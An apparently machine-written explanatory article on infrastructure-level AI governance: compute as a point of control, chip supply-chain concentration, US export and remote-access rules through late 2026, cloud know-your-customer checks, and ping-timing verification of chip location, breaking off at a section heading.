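# Infrastructure-level controls for AI: computing hardware, training runs and model weights

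## Why chips, training runs and model weights are proposed as points of control

Infrastructure-level controls on artificial intelligence (AI) regulate what a developer needs to build an AI system, rather than how people use it afterwards. Proposals concentrate on the chips that do the calculation, the training run in which a model acquires its abilities, and the model's weights, the file of numbers that the run produces. A government can license the sale of chips, and it can require companies to declare large training runs or guard the weights against foreign spies. Some rules of this kind are already law, and others exist only as engineering proposals.

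Regulators control most other products through rules on sale and use and through liability for harm. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for controlling hardware. It predicts that AI will get similar rules too, but argues that they will not be enough against the worst risks. Anyone who has a copy of a model can run it on fairly little hardware, so no authority can count on finding every copy. The damage also need not be proportional to how much a model is used. If a model helps someone design a pathogen even once, the design can then circulate without the model. If both points hold, some of the control has to come earlier, while the model is still being built.

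### From the chip factory to the deployed model

"Compute" means both the computing work that goes into training or running an AI system and the hardware that does the work. The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

An AI chip is a processor built to do very many operations in parallel. It begins as a logic die, a piece of silicon on which a factory has printed circuits with light. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength. The die then needs fast memory beside it. *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes the usual method, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The packaging plant sets the die and several stacks of high-bandwidth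 memory (HBM) side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Epoch AI estimates that the factory makes the die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about eight weeks before shipping. Analysts use one such chip, Nvidia's H100, as a unit and express other chips as "H100-equivalents".

A data-centre operator installs thousands of chips and links them with fast networking so that they can share one calculation. The developer, who often rents the chips from a cloud company, loads a neural network onto them. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. In the main stage of training, the chips run a stretch of text through the formula to predict the next fragment, compare the prediction with the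 real fragment, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of fragments. The developer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, partly so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. Further training on chosen examples and on feedback then turns the raw model into a product.

The next stage is inference, which means running the finished model to produce outputs. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips to run, while training at the frontier needs tens of thousands. Inference still takes most of the world's AI compute because so many people use the models.

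### One training run in numbers

A rule of thumb links the size of a model to the compute that training takes:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working back through the network to calculate how each weight should change takes about four more. The rule is an approximation, and in models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number in use.

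Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose the developer has 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s. (An H100's peak is about 10^15 at the usual precision, but chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data.) Together they do 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so the run takes 9 million seconds, or about 104 days. It uses 25 million chip-hours, which cost $50 million at an assumed rent of two dollars per chip-hour.

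At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters take up 800 GB. That fits on one ordinary hard drive and can be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little under two hours.

### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties of compute. The first is that large amounts of it are detectable. At their figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, the 10,000 chips in the example draw nearly 13 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. A load like that needs a substantial building, a grid connection and permits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, so the example is only slightly above that threshold. Identifying what a data centre is used for is harder than finding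 it, because one that trains a frontier model can look much like one that stores photographs from outside.

Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it. It is a rival good too, because nobody else can use a chip's capacity while one customer's job occupies it. Someone who breaks into a cluster over the network loses access once the operator notices and cuts them off.

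Computing hardware is also quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, and every chip has a known speed, memory and bandwidth to its neighbours, so the count limits how much computation the owner can have done. A regulator can work out from a purchase record that the cluster in the example needs at least about 289 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, unless its chips do more useful work per second. Quantifiability also lets lawmakers write a compute threshold into a statute, as the EU did in its AI Act with 10^25 FLOP, which the example run exceeds.

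The last property is that very few companies can make the chips at all. Sastry and colleagues scored the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same scale:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
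| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These judgements come from people who were arguing for compute governance, and another group might rate a cell or two differently. But the gap between the first column and the next two is hard to dispute. Data and algorithms are information. A company can keep them secret, but once they are out, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem" and cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Copyright, contracts and criminal law restrain copying only weakly across borders, and they mainly bind people who were already inclined to obey. Talent is hard to control for a different reason, which is that states cannot track and ration researchers as they might chips without violating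 civil liberties.

Controlling compute doesn't help if the amount used to train a model is a poor guide to its danger. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) itself gives the standard counter-example. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts do, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, under a three-hundredth of the example run. Any compute rule strict enough to cover a dangerous specialised model of that size would also cover many harmless ones. The argument therefore applies to large general-purpose models, and it weakens even for them as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

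Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which raises a possible conflict of interest. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion on that account "healthy" in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper. Critics had already warned that licensing for large-scale compute could raise barriers to entry and invite regulatory capture, which would benefit the biggest developers.

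### How concentrated the supply chain is in late 2026

One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the world's EUV machines. It has a single supplier of optics for them, the German firm Zeiss, according to Kyriasoglou and Engle in *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools*. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that each machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML uses about 5,100 suppliers. This complexity largely explains why no competitor has appeared.

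Taiwan's TSMC uses those machines to make about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, by Epoch AI's estimate, and controls essentially all CoWoS packaging. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that the company's share of all contract chipmaking, including older technology, reached a record 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung next at 5.9 per cent. Three companies make HBM. In the same quarter, SK hynix had a 50 per cent share, Samsung 33 and Micron 18, according to figures from Counterpoint's analysts cited in CNews' *Дерзкий новичок из Китая взялся за выпуск передовой памяти для ИИ-ускорителей* (2026) (the sum exceeds 100 because of rounding).

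These bottlenecks differ in how much of their output goes to AI. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic dies. Most of the rest go into phones and other products. An inspector could therefore track AI chip production more closely by counting packages or memory stacks than by counting wafers. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that there are so few plants in the world that governments acting together could halt production of new AI chips altogether if they had to. They claim only that this is technically feasible and do not discuss the politics.

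China has the strongest reason to end this concentration, but forecasts put a commercial Chinese EUV machine about a decade or more away. The head of Zeiss's semiconductor business told Bloomberg that 15 years was a "reasonable assumption", and analysts at the bank UBS wrote of at least a decade. Low and colleagues use the late 2030s as their baseline for commercial-scale machines. A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, has shown a prototype EUV light source and promises to commercialise it in three to five years, but the specialists consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that a viable machine will follow within a decade. Zeiss has a commercial stake, since it sells to ASML and opposes wider export controls, but people with quite different stakes give similar dates.

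Memory looks less secure as a bottleneck. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) found in November that no Chinese firm could yet make HBM in volume. But CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, was preparing limited output of HBM3E, which is a generation behind the newest. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips were usable, compared with about 70 per cent at SK hynix, but buyers who cannot get the Korean product may accept CXMT's.

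Controlling a bottleneck also restricts only new supply, not what buyers already own. The Russian trade-press report *Китайские чипмейкеры накопили 343 иммерсионных DUV-сканера* (2026) cites a Washington think-tank's count of 343 ASML immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the previous type, in Chinese factories. By exposing each wafer several times, those factories can make 7-nanometre-class chips without EUV, though this takes longer and spoils more wafers. China bought roughly 70 per cent of ASML's immersion machines in 2024 and 68 per cent in 2025, while successive restrictions were coming into force. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports a similar pattern for memory. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers outside the big four took about 38 per cent of HBM supply, which is consistent with reports of Chinese stockpiling ahead of US controls. Concentrated supply therefore gives a government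 leverage, but buyers can stockpile between the announcement of a control and the date it takes effect.

### The run and the file

The training run is the last stage before a capability exists, so a government that wants to prevent a model, rather than track down its copies later, would act then. Before the run begins, a regulator can inspect only hardware and plans. During the run, the developer in the example uses 10,000 chips on one job for 104 days, at one site or a few, and anyone with access can test the checkpoints as they appear. Once the run ends, the model is a file, and any copy of it works the same as the original.

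A model's abilities build up over the training run, so the line between an unfinished model and a finished one is somewhat blurred. A checkpoint from day 90 is already a working model, probably not much worse than the final one, so stopping the run then still leaves a model that needs guarding. Developers can also add abilities after the main run with comparatively little compute, and a control on that run alone would miss them.

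Weights are very costly to make but, in the example, nearly free to copy. Their "High" in the last row of the table reflects how few developers can produce a frontier model, so at first only a handful of organisations have anything to guard. The low scores above it apply once a copy is outside the developer's control. Customs officers can impound chips, and chips wear out, but nobody can recall a file that has been copied. Using the weights does take hardware. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so loading the example model takes ten of them, and the working data needs more. But a small company or a criminal group could obtain ten or twenty chips. Controls on weights therefore aim to prevent the first unauthorised copy, whether through theft or through a publication that somebody later regrets.

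### Attestation

Many proposed controls on chips depend on attestation, in which a chip produces a signed statement about its identity and the software it is running. During manufacture, the maker places a secret key inside the chip, where in principle nobody can read it, and keeps a public record of the matching verification key. When the chip starts up, a small trusted circuit computes a digital fingerprint of the software being loaded. A remote inspector then sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs this number and the fingerprint together with its secret key and returns the result. The inspector checks the signature against the maker's record and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. The random number prevents the chip from reusing an old response. If everything matches, the inspector knows that a particular genuine chip is currently running particular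 software, but not where the chip is or what the software is being used for. The inspector cannot rely on the result at all if someone has extracted the key or the maker is dishonest.

### What a control can do

Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute governance into visibility, allocation and enforcement. It helps to identify which of these a proposal offers, because supporters often claim more than one and critics often fault it for failing at something it was never meant to do.

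Visibility means that an authority can find out who is developing what. If a cloud company had to report its largest customers, a regulator would learn that somebody had booked 10,000 chips for three and a half months, but would not gain any power to stop them. An international register of chips, or attestation alone, would likewise provide information without the power to intervene. Visibility also puts confidentiality at risk, because a regulator's files on every frontier project would be an excellent target for spies.

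Allocation changes who gets compute. Export controls deny chips to some buyers, while public computing centres give computing time to universities that could not otherwise afford it. Neither measure limits what recipients may build. Allocation gives economic and political power to whoever controls it, and much of the criticism concerns that power.

Ordinary law enforces rules partly by fining people after they break them, but hardware could prevent some violations beforehand. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that can form fast connections with only a small number of others, so that nobody could assemble 10,000 of them into one efficient training cluster. No such chip existed in 2024. More speculatively, they describe a cryptographic "start switch" for the riskiest training runs that works only when several parties agree, similar to the locks on nuclear weapons. These designs have the most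 potential for enforcement but also the greatest risk of abuse, because a switch meant to stop reckless developers could also be used against political opponents.

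## Controlling who may buy or rent AI chips

The United States has used its position in the chip supply chain to build a licensing system that reaches most of the world. In October 2022 it began requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to China. In November 2026 it extended the requirement to data centres in other countries that rent such chips to Chinese companies.

### How an export licence works

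The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, issues the licences. Whether a seller needs one depends first on how fast the chip is. BIS measures speed by total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000, which is above the main limit of 4,800 for data-centre chips.

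Licensing also depends on the chips' destination. Until November 2026 a seller needed a licence for about 40 countries, by the count in Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). BIS is strictest with Macau and with Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It normally reviews applications for these destinations under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it refuses by default. For the other countries on the list, such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, the 2023 rules set a presumption of approval, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). In a "case-by-case" review, BIS starts with neither presumption.

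The rules also cover Chinese companies that take delivery outside China. Since November 2023, a seller has needed a licence to supply any company that has its headquarters in Macau or an embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent does, wherever the chips are going. The requirement also applies to resale. A distributor in Singapore needs a US licence to resell H100s to China (a re-export) or to supply them to a Chinese company's local subsidiary (an in-country transfer). The US claims jurisdiction even over chips made in Taiwan, because they are the product of American technology. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence.

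Controlling who may buy AI chips depends largely on what the seller knows about the buyer. The paperwork for a lawful sale in Singapore looks the same whether or not the buyer plans to send the servers on to Shenzhen.

### From the first controls to the H200

The October 2022 rule defined a restricted chip by its speed and its interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. A designer could keep a fast chip legal by slowing its connections, and Nvidia did so with versions made for China. A year later BIS dropped the bandwidth test and added one for performance density, or performance relative to die size. The new test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips, each under the speed limit, into a system as powerful as the restricted chips. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory through the Federal Register's *Foreign-Produced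 Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024).

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed chips worldwide. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), the rule gave close allies almost unrestricted access and embargoed countries none. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, each had a national cap on total TPP, which companies without special approval had to share. The American chipmakers' trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025), called the rule "poorly calibrated" and objected that it covered mainstream products, including consumer ones, regardless of what buyers did with them or how large their clusters were. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026, including its controls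 on exporting model weights.

Meanwhile the administration had loosened the rules for China itself. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory, to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second moved from presumed denial to case-by-case review, on several conditions:

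- The seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to users in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.
- The Chinese buyer must screen remote users of the chips, and the seller must give BIS a list of those based in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

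The relaxation covered only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations elsewhere, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

Commerce went on to approve nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. These figures come from licensing records that a House committee chairman released, cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The approved chips would be enough for 88 clusters of the size used in the example run, but none had shipped as of May. Nvidia said on its latest earnings call that it has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland. It is unclear whether any chips shipped in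 between.

### Renting instead of buying

These rules mainly concerned where a chip went and who received it. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that this left Chinese companies able to rent restricted chips in data centres outside China, including in Southeast Asia. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company lawfully buys 10,000 H100s. A Chinese developer uploads its code and training text, trains the 400-billion-parameter model for 104 days, and downloads the weights in an afternoon. The chips never leave Malaysia or change owner, but the developer gets the same model as if it had bought them.

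Renting out chips leaves the supplier with more control than selling them. A cloud company can disconnect a customer, and its government can order it to, but nobody outside China can confiscate a chip in Shenzhen. This is a reason to let Chinese companies rent chips under supervision rather than push them towards smugglers or domestic chips. But the supplier's control is useful only if someone supervises the customer and steps in before it has downloaded the model weights.

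### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. A seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or an embargoed country. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual for an agency's own regulation.

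Significant means more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to TechCrunch's conversion in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each H100 again does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, 750 of them do 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s together, and the example run would take

(3.6 × 10^25) ÷ (3 × 10^17) = 1.2 × 10^8 seconds, or about 3.8 years.

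A Chinese company just under the threshold therefore cannot train a model of that size in any useful time. It could still train a model that needs a thirtieth of the compute in about 46 days, or run several copies of a finished frontier model.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that sites are linked if a physical or digital connection lets them operate as one pool. A company that rented 700 chips from each of several unrelated providers would seem to stay outside the rule if it used them separately. If it connected the chips for a single training run, the sites might count as linked.

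The seller must find out who the data centre's customers are and how the data centre checks them, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knew of the restricted use. The rule also covers go-betweens, such as a European company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

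The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre installed years ago. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that an operator needs a licence for the change of use if it starts to serve Chinese companies above the threshold. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide case by case. Legal 500 notes that BIS has not explained its criteria or what happens if an operator's application is still pending at the deadline.

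The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a user sees. The exemption helps Chinese shopping and social media companies, but the same chips can also train language models. To check that the exemption applied, an inspector would have to find out what the chips were running, for example by classifying workloads.

BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need a licence, because it considers diversion to China more likely there. Companies with American parents are exempt if the seller files reports. BIS is more lenient with the United Arab Emirates, where most transfers have a presumption of approval and pre-approved companies need no licence. BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister has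 said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

The combined effect of the January and November rules is as follows:

| Where the chips are going | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A user in China, H200 level, exported from the US | Licence, case by case if the seller meets the January conditions |
| A user in China, faster chips | Licence, presumption of denial |
| A Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia | Licence, presumption of denial |
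| A Malaysian company's data centre in Malaysia | Licence |
| An American company's data centre in Malaysia | No licence for the destination, but reports |
| A data centre abroad that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Licence, case by case |

Part of the legal basis is disputed. BIS asserts that an older rule already covered a rental if a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's compute, and it advises companies that did not treat such rentals as covered to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable". The controls referred to exports, and a customer who logs in from Beijing does not obviously receive one, though law firms that advise cloud companies also have an interest in contesting BIS's claims.

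The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips if it finds a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). That power could cover a data centre in Virginia with a Chinese customer. The November rule does not obviously apply there, because it operates through the supply and use of chips abroad.

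### Know-your-customer checks

Both the January and the November rules assume that cloud companies know who their customers are. Know-your-customer checks come from banking, where they are meant to stop criminals from moving money under false names. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises a version for compute proposed by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim. Under their proposal, the provider verifies the customer's identity, ultimate owners, key personnel and stated purpose. It then adds up the customer's chip-hours and issues warnings when the total reaches set fractions of a regulatory threshold. Most of the data already exists in billing systems, and the provider does not look at the customer's code or training data.

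At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, an H100 does 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. A customer with 10,000 chips would reach that threshold in 29 days, and a warning at half the threshold would come on day 15. But the provider cannot tell from chip-hours alone how efficiently the customer uses the chips, or whether the customer trained one large model or ran thousands of small jobs. If the provider assumes every chip runs at peak speed to be safe, it must treat the threshold as reached after 2.8 million chip-hours, which this customer would use in less than 12 days, and some of the customers it reports will be far below the limit.

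Ansari considers the checks straightforward for a single provider but difficult across several, because a customer can divide its work between companies or countries. It can also use providers one after another. If it trains for three million chip-hours with one, then moves the checkpoint to a second and continues, neither provider would count even half of the threshold. To catch this, providers would have to pool their totals and recognise the same customer behind different company names. US policy has not stayed in place long enough to test such checks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

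Pooling the totals would also harm privacy much more. A provider already knows how much computing its own customers buy, but a leak from a shared register would show competitors which companies were preparing large models and roughly when they would finish. Smaller customers would have to disclose their owners and plans for no benefit to security, unless the duty applied only above a high number of chip-hours. Under the November rule, a company that sells chips may now also learn who rents from the cloud companies it supplies.

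### The bills in Congress

Commerce can loosen export rules as easily as it tightens them, and Congress currently has no formal say. The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced in the House, would require Commerce to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before it approves certain licences for China. Congress could then block a licence with a joint resolution. But the president could veto the resolution, so Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to stop a sale the administration was determined to allow. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January.

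The version revised for the annual defence bill goes further, though accounts of it differ. Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China and other countries of concern, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips and on remote access to them. The H200 is one generation older than Blackwell, so a ban on Blackwell chips would not by itself end the case-by-case licences.

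The Match Act concerns chipmaking machines. US officials would first negotiate with allies, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, and the administration would then have to impose controls on foreign toolmakers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. An earlier draft would have barred these companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the bill would now require them to get US permission. The permission requirement could become the bill's most important provision because it would cover the immersion machines already in Chinese factories, which need regular maintenance.

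Both bills were close to passing in early December 2026. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed, approved adding them to the defence bill, together with the Chip Security Act on tracking chips' locations. By 4 December congressional leaders had not yet published the text, and both houses still had to vote on the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but individual provisions are less certain to survive. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed at this stage. The Remote Access Security Act is not among the three, although the AI Overwatch Act also has provisions on remote access.

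Nvidia's position has weakened since then. In late October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed that a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Standard reports that Nvidia has since signalled that it is open to some limits on exports to US adversaries, after years of resisting tighter controls.

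### How much smuggling there is

The published totals are alarming but hard to interpret. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites analysts' estimates that more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. It gives no range or method. The total may also include legal sales, because Nvidia designed its downgraded chips so that it could lawfully sell them to China. Even if it does not, a million of these slower chips do much less work than a million H100s. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much restricted computing power has been smuggled.

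CSIS also repeats an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. This would be a different kind of evasion, in which a barred company has its own designs made under another name. The November rule is meant to make this harder. Chip factories and packaging plants must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted, and BIS has reduced the ways they can rebut that presumption for designers in countries that need a licence.

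According to New York Times reporting that Lau and colleagues summarise, Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months on suspicion of smuggling, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025 after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. A listing is an administrative measure that requires no conviction. It cuts off further lawful supply but does not recover any chips that have already gone to China.

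CSIS argues that BIS lacks the staff and tools to follow chips through complex supply chains, and recommends more investigators, including some stationed abroad. That seems right however much smuggling there is, because a licensing system that covers some 45 countries requires paperwork to be checked in many more places.

### Whether the controls work

Supporters argue that the United States should not sell a rival the means to catch up. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, defended the November rule on this ground in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). BIS specifically warns of weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The argument doesn't require a complete blockade, because Chinese developers with fewer chips can train fewer large models and serve fewer users.

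China's lag in high-bandwidth memory and EUV machines supports this case. Chinese buyers have also stockpiled, rented and allegedly smuggled American chips, which few would have done if domestic chips had been as good.

Critics reply that the controls reduce American companies' sales and give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia said in August that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, although it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. CSIS reports that Beijing has used the controls to justify large investments in domestic firms such as Biren and Moore Threads. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia may buy from these firms instead, and those sales fund their next designs. Other countries may also look for suppliers that the US government cannot control. CSIS compares this to the F-35 fighter, which Spain,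 Portugal and Switzerland have recently reconsidered buying, partly because they worry about American control through its software.

It is hard to tell how much of this the controls caused. China made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before October 2022, so some of the investment would have happened anyway. Beijing has also discouraged purchases from Nvidia, so US controls don't account for all of the company's lost sales. In July 2025, weeks after the Trump administration lifted a restriction on Nvidia's H20, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors in the chip, which Nvidia denied. China may not buy the chips that the US allows Nvidia to sell, which weakens the claim that looser rules would keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware.

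Both sides of the debate over export controls cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with competitive language models. CSIS attributes its success to chips bought before the ban, sanctioned imports and smuggled hardware, and concludes that controls can delay China's progress but not decisively block it. That is a reason to doubt that the controls can stop a determined developer. But if this account is correct, DeepSeek depended on American chips, so its success does not show that a Chinese company can do without them.

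The disagreement is therefore largely about timescale. If the next few years of AI development matter most, even a control that some chips get past is valuable, because Chinese factories cannot replace the missing chips that quickly. Over 15 years the critics have the stronger case, since by then China may have a complete supply chain that US licensing cannot restrict. The US has also never applied the controls consistently. Within one year it approved nearly 880,000 chips for buyers in China and then restricted data centres elsewhere from renting those buyers more than about 750.

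## Checking where chips are

An export licence specifies a destination, but the US government has few ways to learn whether the chips stay there. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the usual smuggling route. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a country such as Malaysia, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Location verification is meant to show which chips have moved.

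### Timing a reply

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) recommends timing how long a chip takes to answer a message, or ping. The check has four steps:

1. A landmark, which is an ordinary server at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key, as in attestation, and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip maker's record.
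4. The landmark converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The last step uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

d ≤ vt/2

Here d is the distance between chip and landmark, v is the speed of the signal, and t is the time from challenge to reply. The formula halves the time because the signal goes there and back. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km per second, so the chip can be at most 100 km from the landmark for each millisecond (ms) of round-trip time. In a vacuum, light travels about 300,000 km per second, which raises the limit to 150 km.

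Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 3 ms. At fibre speed, the chip must be within 300 km. A reply from Guangdong, in southern China, about 2,600 km away, would take about 26 ms, or 17 ms even at the speed of light in a vacuum, so the regulator can rule Guangdong out. The regulator cannot tell whether the chip is in Singapore or Malaysia, because Kuala Lumpur is also about 300 km away. A second and third landmark would narrow the chip's location to the area within range of all three.

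Real replies take longer than the minimum because internet traffic follows indirect routes and waits in queues. IAPS applied the method to measured delays between data centres, using a landmark in Osaka. The round trip to Tokyo took 9.3 ms, which means the data centre is at most 933 km from Osaka and cannot be in China. The round trip to Shanghai took 48.5 ms, which allows a distance of up to 4,848 km, so a regulator could not rule out China and would have reason to investigate.

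A cautious regulator would base the calculation on the speed of light in a vacuum, since a smuggler might use a radio or laser link faster than fibre. But at that speed the distance limit for the Tokyo reply becomes 1,400 km, which just reaches Shanghai, so an honest owner in Japan would fail the check. IAPS thinks this could happen in more than half of cases. Landmarks closer to the data centres would help.

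### Cheating the clock

An operator can easily hide a chip's position by delaying its reply, but can't make the chip look nearer, because the signal still has to cover the real distance. If a chip in Guangdong answers a landmark in Singapore after 60 ms, the response time shows only that the chip is within 6,000 km. Forwarding the challenge through a machine in Singapore doesn't help a smuggler either, because the signed reply from Guangdong still takes at least 26 ms over fibre. IAPS therefore proposes a hard time limit that a chip must meet to pass. A late answer doesn't establish where the chip is, but it gives the regulator a reason to investigate that chip.

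The method is easier to cheat when the regulator uses it to find a chip rather than to rule places out. The regulator must then estimate the chip's position from typical delays, and an operator can slow the replies to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites an experiment from 2010 in which added delays moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. An operator can also rent dark fibre, a private line without the usual congestion, to answer faster than the regulator expects. Or it can break into the landmarks; in another study that IAPS cites, an attacker who controlled a third of them shifted the estimate by about 700 km.

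Signal travel times may not show which side of a border a chip is on, even when nobody is cheating. Kaliningrad, in Russia, is only about 100 km from Gdansk, in Poland, so the difference in travel time is about one millisecond, which ordinary network delays can easily hide.

### How the alternatives compare

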